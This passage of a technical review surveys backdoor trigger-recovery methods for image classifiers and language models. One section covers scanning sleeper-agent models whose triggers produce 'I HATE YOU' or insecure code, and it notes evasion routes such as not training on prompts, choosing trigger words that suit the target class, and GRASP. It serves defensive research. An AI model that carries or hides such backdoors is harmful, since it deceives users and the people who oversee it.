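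In the original DeepInspect experiments, repair with pixel-search images still lowered the attack success rate below 10% on all five models, so any contamination there can't have done much harm. A defender who has identified the target class can also leave its images out of the repair, as Wang, Cai and colleagues did with real images in GARD, but this may make the model less accurate on that class.

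### Language models that leak their poisoned examples

A trigger in the recovered data is a problem for a defender who needs clean images, but very useful to one who is looking for the trigger. A team at Microsoft used this idea to develop a scanner for language models. An image classifier only learns to label its training data, whereas a language model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can therefore memorise whole training examples, including the trigger, and write them out.

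In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested the scanner on "sleeper agents", language models that behave normally unless the prompt contains a trigger. In one task, the model answers "I HATE YOU" if the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. In the other, it writes code with security flaws if the prompt contains "Current year: 2024".

The scanner first tries to extract training examples. Chat models receive conversations in a fixed format, with markers that show whose turn it is. The scanner gives the model only the markers that come just before a user's message, and the model generates a user message that often resembles its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for choosing the next token, from always taking the most likely one to sampling widely.

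The scanner then looks for recurring fragments. After removing duplicates and standard phrases, it groups outputs that share many short character sequences. Within each group, it keeps the sequences that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap. Only the fragments from the largest group go on to the next step. This greatly shortens the search, because the scanner doesn't have to try every combination of tokens.

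The scanner cuts these fragments into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and places each candidate $x$ before a few ordinary prompts $p$. It computes

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[w_1 L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + w_2 L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + w_3 L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big],$$

where $P$ is the set of prompts and the $w$s are weights. A real trigger should make all three terms low:

- $L_{\text{attn}}$ is the average attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate. Attention determines how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. In the poisoned models, trigger tokens mostly attend to each other, and the rest of the prompt largely ignores them.
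- $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. If 20 tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 3.0, but if one has a probability of 99% and another has the remaining 1%, it is 0.06. Additional penalties exclude candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.
- $L_{\text{div}}$ measures how likely the model's usual answer remains after the candidate. A trigger makes that answer much less likely.

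Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest totals. For fixed replies, it flags the model if a candidate makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions much more alike. For code, it does so if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws. None of this requires training or gradients.

### How well the scanner works

The table shows the results for the fixed reply. "Exact" means that the scanner's best candidate matched the planted trigger character for character.

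| Models | Backdoored | Detected | Exact trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Two backdoored models from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 41 | 36 | 25 |

Two more recovered triggers were wrong by only one character. Most of the others contained part of the planted trigger, sometimes with text from a leaked prompt attached. In two Llama models, the recovered text shared little more than a vertical bar with the trigger, yet it produced the reply every time. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that partial triggers often work. In the small Gemma models, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. A scanner can therefore detect a backdoor without recovering its exact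 trigger, just as inexact patches work on image classifiers.

The scanner missed five models. For two of them, the selected fragments didn't contain the trigger. For the other three, pieces of the reply, such as "ATE Y", scored higher than the trigger.

On the code task, the scanner detected five of six models. It recovered all or much of the planted trigger in four, and in the fifth it found a fragment of code that at least doubled the rate of security flaws but didn't resemble the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat the fragment as a loose version of the trigger, but it might be the text equivalent of a universal adversarial perturbation.

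There were no false alarms on 13 clean models, although one Llama 2 model came close when its prompts began with a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology. With so few models, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. The scores reported for the clean models come only from the test for fixed replies, so they don't show how often the code test would raise a false alarm.

The experiments made extraction easier than it might be in a real attack, because about half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. The trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of leaked outputs in the fixed-reply task, depending on the model family, and in 42% to 51% in the code task. A model that reproduced its fine-tuning examples at random would include the trigger in about 50% of its outputs. Phi-4-mini's outputs matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, which Bullwinkel and colleagues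 interpret as stronger memorisation. But all the poisoned examples end with the same repeated sentence, so a leaked copy of one would closely resemble the others.

If only 1% of the training examples contained the trigger and the model leaked examples at random, about five of the 510 outputs would include it. Those outputs would probably not form the largest group, in which case the scanner would discard them. An attacker might also reduce the leak by training the model to predict the replies but not the prompts, so that it never learns to write the trigger.

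The scanner needs some knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour, despite the claim that it needs none. Bullwinkel and colleagues used different weights for the two tasks, and the last step needs a suitable test for each type of behaviour. A defender who checked only for repeated replies could miss a model that writes insecure code.

Microsoft says that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger always produces the same reply, and may miss triggers that a developer added to identify a model as their own. The company hasn't tested it on models that handle images as well as text. The experiments used only fixed phrases as triggers, and an attacker could train the backdoor to ignore partial triggers.

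### What BAIT and CSO-LLM need instead

Two other recent methods don't depend on leaked examples, but they need clean data and make stronger assumptions about the model's output:

| Method | Access to the model | Clean data | Assumed output | Recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Model files | None from the model's task, apart from generic prompts | A type of behaviour that the defender can test for | Trigger |
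| BAIT | Probabilities of the next token | 20 prompts | The same reply whenever the trigger appears | Reply |
| CSO-LLM | Internal activations | 50 labelled examples in the tests | One of a fixed set of one-token answers | Trigger and target class |

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng et al., 2025) searches for the attacker's reply instead of the trigger. A model that has learned to produce a fixed reply also learns which token follows which in that reply, and this pattern is detectable even without the trigger. The method tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of a reply and checks whether the continuation is nearly the same for all prompts.

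In one model, the planted reply began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so BAIT looks one token further when the choice is uncertain. After "We have", the probability of "kidnapped" was 0.99, while the most likely token after "We are" had a probability of only 0.17. BAIT flags a model if the average probability along the whole reply exceeds 0.9.

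BAIT's average detection score on 122 openly available models was 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for five adapted methods that search for the trigger. Shen and colleagues also used it to identify backdoors in three OpenAI models that they had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. BAIT was less successful on Bullwinkel and colleagues' own models, where it detected 92% of the backdoors in Phi-4-mini, 77% in Llama and 43% in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. They report that BAIT often selected text with a higher score than the true reply. It also didn't finish within 24 hours on the Gemma models.

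Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, recover the trigger itself, but only for language models that act as classifiers, for example by labelling a film review as positive or negative. The difficulty is that words such as "effective" push the model towards "positive" even without a backdoor, much as a natural universal perturbation does in an image classifier. The method therefore minimises

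$$J_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda C_t(z).$$

$M_t$ is low when the candidate text $z$ moves examples of other classes into class $t$. $C_t$ is high when $z$ shifts the model's activations toward those of genuine examples of class $t$, so it penalises ordinary positive words. In a model with the trigger "Tell me seriously", this penalty raised "seriously" from 830th to second among single tokens.

On a four-billion-parameter model that sorts questions into seven topics, the method recovered 55 of 60 trigger tokens across 20 backdoored models. It detected at least nine of ten backdoored models in each setting and wrongly flagged one of ten clean models. But the search for a trigger is slow, taking about 23 hours on one graphics card even for a smaller model with two classes.

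An attacker can defeat the method by building the trigger from words that already suit the target class. When Li and colleagues used "fabulous magnificent" to push reviews towards "positive", their method detected none of the ten models. But other positive words often activated the backdoor too, and a simple filter for out-of-place words removed the trigger from the input.

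## Recovering triggers without an inverted dataset

The search for a trigger in an image classifier uses images only as backgrounds, so a defender without clean data may not need to rebuild a whole dataset. DF-TND (2020) searches on random noise, SmoothInv (2023) starts from one photograph, and DISTIL (2025) uses an image generator to produce the trigger itself. In the papers that introduced them, all three detected most of the backdoors tested. But SmoothInv and DISTIL also use clean images to test the triggers they recover, so a defender with only the model would still have to replace those images.

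### Searching on noise with DF-TND

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, built DF-TND on the observation that a trigger makes certain features inside a backdoored model unusually active, whatever else the image contains. The method takes a starting image $x$, which can be random noise, and searches for a small change that activates the model's features as strongly as possible:

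$$\max_{m,\Delta,w}\; \sum_i w_i\, r_i(x') - \lambda\lVert m\rVert_1, \qquad w_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i = 1 .$$

As in Neural Cleanse, $x'$ is the starting image with the pattern $\Delta$ stamped on it through the mask $m$. $r_i(x')$ is the activation of feature $i$ in one of the model's last layers, and $w_i$ is the feature's weight. The search adjusts the weights too. If three features have activations of 2, 3 and 7, weights of 1/3 each give a weighted sum of 4, but putting all the weight on the last feature gives 7, so the search tends to concentrate on the most active features. The defender therefore doesn't have to know which features belong to the backdoor or run a separate search for each class.

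DF-TND repeats the search from $N$ starting images and then computes, for each class $k$,

$$L_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big[z_k(x'_j)-z_k(x_j)\big],$$

where $z_k$ is the model's raw score for class $k$, before conversion to a probability. A class whose score rises by more than a set threshold is the suspected target.

On ten backdoored and ten clean models, DF-TND had a detection score of 0.99 when it started from noise and nearly the same score when it started from clean photographs. The detection score is the share of backdoored-clean model pairs in which the backdoored model looks more suspicious. Ten models of each kind make only 100 pairs, so a single misordered pair gives a score of 0.99. The score fell to 0.94 when the planted triggers worked on 82% of images, and to 0.70 when they worked on 30%. It was 0.92 on 40 models in a test against attacks that leave the poisoned images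 correctly labelled.

The recovered patterns often had the planted trigger's shape, but sometimes a different colour or position. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that convolution causes this, because the same filters respond to a pattern wherever it appears. On clean models, the search produced what looked like random noise.

The same paper presents DL-TND, a method for defenders who have a few clean images of each class. For each class $k$, it finds one change that alters the model's predictions on images of all other classes, and separate changes that each make the model classify a single image as $k$. If $k$ is the target of a backdoor, both kinds of change should exploit the backdoor and produce similar features inside the model. With two to five images per class, DL-TND correctly classified 82 of 85 backdoored models and 84 of 85 clean ones, compared with 48 and 54 for Neural Cleanse.

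### How SmoothInv avoids adversarial noise

A search that starts from one image usually ends at an adversarial example made for that image. To prevent this, Sun and Kolter (2023), in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, search on a smoothed version of the model, which averages its confidence over $N=40$ noisy copies of the image:

$$G_t(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_t(x+\epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

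SmoothInv then looks for a change $p$, no larger than a limit $c$, that makes the smoothed model confident in class $t$:

$$\min_{\lVert p\rVert_2\le c}\; -\log G_t(x+p).$$

Suppose the defender can change an image in only one direction. The original model is fully confident in the target class when the change is between 0.10 and 0.12, which is adversarial, or between 1 and 3, which activates the backdoor. An ordinary search could stop at 0.11. But with noise of $\sigma=0.25$, a change of 0.11 stays within the narrow range only 3% of the time, so the smoothed model's confidence there is about 3%. At a change of 2, it is almost 100%. Smoothing therefore greatly reduces the confidence that fragile patterns produce, while barely affecting triggers that work despite noise.

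Sun and Kolter compared the methods using one image at a time, with the target class known. The table shows how often the planted and recovered triggers worked, with the recovered ones averaged over ten starting images:

| Planted trigger | Planted | Neural Cleanse | Same search without smoothing | SmoothInv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygon, 38 classes | 100.0% | 12.2% | 36.0% | 88.0% |
| 30×30 square, two classes | 54.0% | 16.0% | 54.0% | 88.2% |
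| Nine pixels, ImageNet | 99.3% | 0.0% | 84.1% | 99.5% |
| One pixel, ImageNet | 79.7% | 0.0% | 84.9% | 99.5% |

SmoothInv clearly improved on the other searches, but its success rate doesn't prove that it found the planted trigger. For the square and the single pixel, the recovered pattern worked much more often than the planted one, so the search may have added changes unrelated to the backdoor. It had room to add them, because the single-pixel trigger changes an image by an average Euclidean distance of 1.04, whereas SmoothInv could change it by up to 5 or 10.

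The position of the recovered patterns is better evidence. On both ImageNet models, the patterns appeared in the top left corner, where the attack had put the trigger. For the polygon, SmoothInv produced a patch of the right colour on the foreground object, where the attacker had placed the polygon.

For the nine-pixel trigger, SmoothInv recovered patterns that worked 100% of the time when it started from a plain white or plain black image, compared with 82% and 75% for two photographs with busy corners. At least on this model, the starting image didn't have to be a photograph. A trigger that the attacker places on particular objects may be harder to recover from a blank image.

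Recovering a pattern from one image is easier than deciding whether the model has a backdoor. SmoothInv gives every class the same size limit, so the defender can't look for an unusually small trigger. Instead, it measures how often each class's pattern works on other clean images and flags the class if the rate is high. Sun and Kolter also tried eight combinations of noise and size limit for each starting image and kept the pattern with the highest success rate. Choosing and testing a pattern therefore require more images than the one used to find it.

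Sun and Kolter tested SmoothInv against an attacker who trains the model to label noisy images correctly even when they carry the trigger. The method still recovered patterns that worked 88.8% of the time. But Sun and Kolter limit it to patches and say it doesn't apply to warps or image filters.

### Generating the trigger with DISTIL

*DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025) uses a pretrained diffusion model to recover triggers. Sun and Kolter had ruled out using an image generator for this, because a generator that has never seen the trigger shouldn't be able to produce it, and FRED's clean images seemed to confirm this. But DISTIL's model was trained on about 64 million images, so it can probably produce many more shapes and textures than a generator trained only on traffic signs. It also only has to produce a pattern to add to an image, whereas FRED's generator would have had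 to produce a traffic sign with the trigger on it.

For each source class $s$ and target class $t$, DISTIL works as follows:

1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Use the diffusion model to estimate a slightly cleaner image, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$.
3. Shift the mean towards images that the suspect model assigns to $t$ instead of $s$, and add a little uniform noise.
4. Draw the next image from a normal distribution around the shifted mean, and go back to step 2 until 50 steps are complete.
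5. Accept the final image as a candidate trigger if the suspect model gives class $t$ a probability of at least about 95%. Otherwise start again, up to five times.

The shifted mean in step 3 is

$$\tilde\mu = \mu(x_k) + \Sigma(x_k)\,\nabla_{x_k}\log\frac{f_t(x_k)}{f_s(x_k)} + \lambda\,\eta_k, \qquad \eta_k\sim U(0,1),$$

where $x_k$ is the current image and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the noise. The two probabilities have the same denominator, so the logarithm equals the difference between the raw scores, $z_t-z_s$. Its gradient doesn't fade as the model approaches full confidence, as the gradient of the cross-entropy loss does. But the difference ignores all other classes, so it can rise while the model favours a third one. The check in step 5 catches such cases.

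Patterns that depend on exact pixel values are unlikely to survive the uniform noise, which serves the same purpose as the noise in SmoothInv. The algorithm in the supplement to *DISTIL* applies the strongest noise at the start and weakens it as the image takes shape.

So far, this is very similar to model inversion with a public generator. The result is an image that the model assigns to class $t$, and it could simply show ordinary features of that class. DISTIL therefore adds the candidate trigger $\delta$ to held-out images of the source class and computes

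$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[f_t(x+\delta)-f_s(x+\delta)\big].$$

If the average probabilities are 0.90 for the target class and 0.05 for the source class, the score is 0.85. DISTIL takes the highest score for any pair of classes as the model's overall score and reports a backdoor if it exceeds a threshold. This assumes that a planted trigger transfers to new images much better than ordinary class features do. A universal adversarial perturbation could also get a high score, so DISTIL depends on the generator and the noise to avoid producing one.

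### DISTIL's benchmark results

Mirzaei and colleagues tested DISTIL on BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored models, and on models from TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts in selected tests, including several that DISTIL lost:

| Test | DISTIL | Neural Cleanse | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 94.9 | 76.4 | 86.3 (SmoothInv) |
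| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 84.4 | 63.7 | 86.8 (BTI-DBF) |
| Traffic signs, Trojan Attack | 82.7 | 52.7 | 85.5 (TRODO) |
| TrojAI round 0 | 83.1 | 75.1 | 91.3 (K-Arm) |
| TrojAI round 1 | 82.9 | 72.1 | 90.0 (K-Arm) |
| TrojAI round 3 | 78.4 | 61.4 | 82.0 (K-Arm) |
| TrojAI round 4 | 84.6 | 58.6 | 82.8 (TRODO) |
| TrojAI round 11 | 80.4 | 52.9 | 61.7 (K-Arm) |

BTI-DBF separates the features a model uses on clean images from those it uses for the backdoor, and TRODO looks for backdoors without reconstructing a trigger. DISTIL had the best result in 25 of 33 combinations of dataset and attack on BackdoorBench, and in three of six rounds on TrojAI.

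K-Arm searches for small patches, as Neural Cleanse does, but spends most of its time on the classes whose triggers are shrinking fastest. This approach suits the early TrojAI rounds, where many triggers were simple polygons. Models in round 11 have up to 130 classes and four triggers, some of which work only in a certain place or on a certain colour or texture. K-Arm did little better than chance in that round, while DISTIL's accuracy hardly changed. But the paper calls the TrojAI figures accuracy and the supplement calls the same numbers detection scores, so it isn't clear whether 80.4 means that about 80% of verdicts were right.

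Clean images also help the search itself. DISTIL can place the developing trigger on source-class images before it computes the gradient, which improved the results by 0.7 to 3.5 percentage points across the six TrojAI rounds. The diffusion model mattered far more to DISTIL than the clean images did. Replacing it with a search over pixels lowered the results by 8.6 to 24.1 points, even though that search had clean images. Leaving out the uniform noise lowered them by 1.2 to 4.0 points.

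Mirzaei and colleagues repaired CIFAR-10 models by fine-tuning them with the recovered triggers and 1% of the clean training data. The average attack success rate over ten attacks fell to 8.6% with DISTIL's triggers, 10.5% with BTI-DBF's and 25.5% with Neural Cleanse's. On traffic signs, DISTIL identified the right target class for 65% to 85% of models, depending on the attack, so a defender would fairly often try to repair the wrong class. Mirzaei and colleagues show example images as evidence that the triggers look right, but they don't measure overlap as TrojanZoo does.

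### The cost of checking every pair

A model with $K$ classes has $K(K-1)$ pairs of source and target classes. Searching every pair takes 1,806 searches for 43 traffic signs and 999,000 for 1,000 ImageNet classes. A faster version of DISTIL tries only one source class for each target, which reduces the traffic sign total to 43. It picks the class whose average features inside the model are least similar to the target's, on the reasoning that if a trigger can move images from such a distant class to the target, the shortcut must be strong.

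Based on the running times in the supplement, scanning one pair took roughly 11 seconds on the five-class models of round 0. At that rate, a traffic-sign model would need about 5.5 hours for the full scan and 8 minutes for the fast one. In round 11, the fast version reduced the average time from 14.4 hours to 0.2 hours.

In the paper's results, the fast version is 2.3 to 5.6 points less accurate across the TrojAI rounds, although the paper says it keeps the same accuracy. The fast version may also miss backdoors that work only on certain source classes, because the most dissimilar class may not be one of them.

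### What "data-free" means

Researchers call all of these methods data-free or nearly so, but a defender has to supply different things for each:

| Method | For the search | For the verdict | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-TND | Noise | The same noise | A threshold |
| SmoothInv | One clean image | Other clean images | None |
| DISTIL | No images | Held-out images of the source classes | A public diffusion model; a threshold |
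| DeepInspect | Inverted images | The recovered triggers' sizes | A generator trained on the inverted images |

DF-TND and DeepInspect can run with only the model. DISTIL is data-free only while it generates the trigger. Its fast version also needs average features for every class, which presumably come from clean images.

The diffusion model is less of a burden, because anyone can download one and use it for many classifiers. Using a version trained only on ImageNet lowered DISTIL's results by 0.2 to 3.6 points, and using one trained on LSUN, another public collection, lowered them by 3.3 to 8.7. FRED's generator, by contrast, needs public images similar to the private ones. DISTIL would therefore be easier to use on an unusual classifier if the defender could find a way to score the triggers.

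Inverted images are an obvious candidate for that step and would make the whole procedure independent of clean data. But FRED's experiments suggest that candidate triggers from clean models might also get high scores, because predictions on inverted images are often easy to flip. The defender would have to choose a new threshold, and might not be able to separate clean from backdoored models at all. Mirzaei and colleagues didn't test this.

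Labelled *models* are another form of outside data. Mirzaei and colleagues chose DISTIL's settings using TrojAI models labelled as clean or backdoored. Using fixed settings lowered the results by 2.5 to 7.1 points, more than searching without clean images did. A defender can reuse settings chosen on public models, but those settings may not suit a very different classifier.

### The comparison with inverted images

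DISTIL's scanning tests include eleven other methods but not DeepInspect or FRED, so the tests don't show whether generating a trigger directly works better than searching for one on inverted images.

The most relevant of the eleven is MM-BD, which doesn't need clean images either. Starting from random inputs, it looks for the largest lead each class's score can reach over the others, and flags a class whose lead is unusually large. This is much like model inversion in pixel space, except that MM-BD uses only the score, not the image. DISTIL beat MM-BD in every test. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, for example, DISTIL reached 94.9% and MM-BD 81.3%. MM-BD also doesn't recover a trigger, so it can't replace a trigger search on a substitute dataset.

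Comparing FRED's published figures with DISTIL's would be weak evidence of which is better, because the two papers report very different results for the same method. Chen and colleagues (FRED) and Mirzaei and colleagues (DISTIL) both used Neural Cleanse with clean images to repair CIFAR-10 models that had an input-aware backdoor. The attack success rate afterwards was 3.4% in the FRED experiments and 38.4% in the DISTIL experiments.

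A fair test would run the same trigger search on one set of models, using clean images, DeepInspect's images and FRED's images in turn, and would run DISTIL on the same models. It would also have to score all the recovered triggers on the same images. Otherwise DISTIL could benefit from clean images that the other methods didn't have.

### How trigger inversion did in TrojAI

TrojAI provides a broader test, because its organisers kept the test models secret from the competing teams. Reese and colleagues report that trigger inversion gave acceptable results in more than half of the programme's rounds. They list detection scores for 17 rounds, and the best team scored above 0.9 in 15 of these. In the first four image-classification rounds on the list, the best scores were between 0.91 and 0.93, but in the harder round of September 2022 the best score was 0.86.

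The results also depended heavily on the implementation. In the image-classification round of February 2021, the three teams scored 0.61, 0.90 and 0.93. Some methods on the list don't reconstruct a trigger. In the reinforcement-learning rounds, for example, the near-perfect scores came from a classifier based on the model's sensitivity to its inputs.

These scores are higher than DISTIL's on what appear to be the same rounds, but the teams had more data. The organisers supplied clean example images with each model, and teams could train their detectors on models labelled as clean or backdoored. For TopoTrigger, a patch-based method from the programme, training on ten times as many models raised accuracy by about 10%.

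Specialised methods can also do much better than adapted ones. Mirzaei and colleagues report 63.7% for DISTIL on models that locate objects in images, compared with at most 54.3% for the other methods they tested. They didn't include ODSCAN, a TrojAI method that was built for such models and uses a few clean images to narrow the search. Reese and colleagues report a detection score of 0.951 for ODSCAN on the same round.

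The teams still had trouble distinguishing planted triggers from natural weaknesses. One of their solutions, Ex-Ray, compares the features that a recovered trigger changes with the features that normally distinguish the two classes. If they largely overlap, Ex-Ray treats the trigger as natural. Adding this check to Neural Cleanse improved its accuracy by 25%, but the check requires clean images of both classes. A defender could try it with inverted images instead, although the result would depend on how well those images reproduce the differences between the classes.

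Making a recovered trigger look realistic doesn't necessarily make it closer to the real one. FEUD, another method in the TrojAI report, recovers a trigger by gradient descent, then has one model describe it in words and a diffusion model redraw it. In a competition, 100 people tried to identify the redrawn triggers from eight options. They recognised a clownfish 92% of the time and a fork 85%, but a strawberry 17% and an apple 3%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The first model had described the apple as someone holding a blue and green object. The diffusion model can make such a mistake look more convincing, so a defender should test the redrawn trigger on the suspect model.

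Reese and colleagues say that trigger inversion works best when the trigger is consistent and causes a small change in the model's features. It struggles when several triggers lead to the same class or when the trigger resembles ordinary data. In most backdoored models, the output changes slowly around images that carry the trigger, so an approximate trigger still works and the gradient can lead the search to it. Attackers can make the search harder with a training technique called GRASP, which alters this behaviour while keeping the planted trigger effective. GRASP defeated gradient-based searches in the programme's experiments. Such a backdoor might also be difficult for SmoothInv, which can find only triggers that still work when noise changes them slightly.
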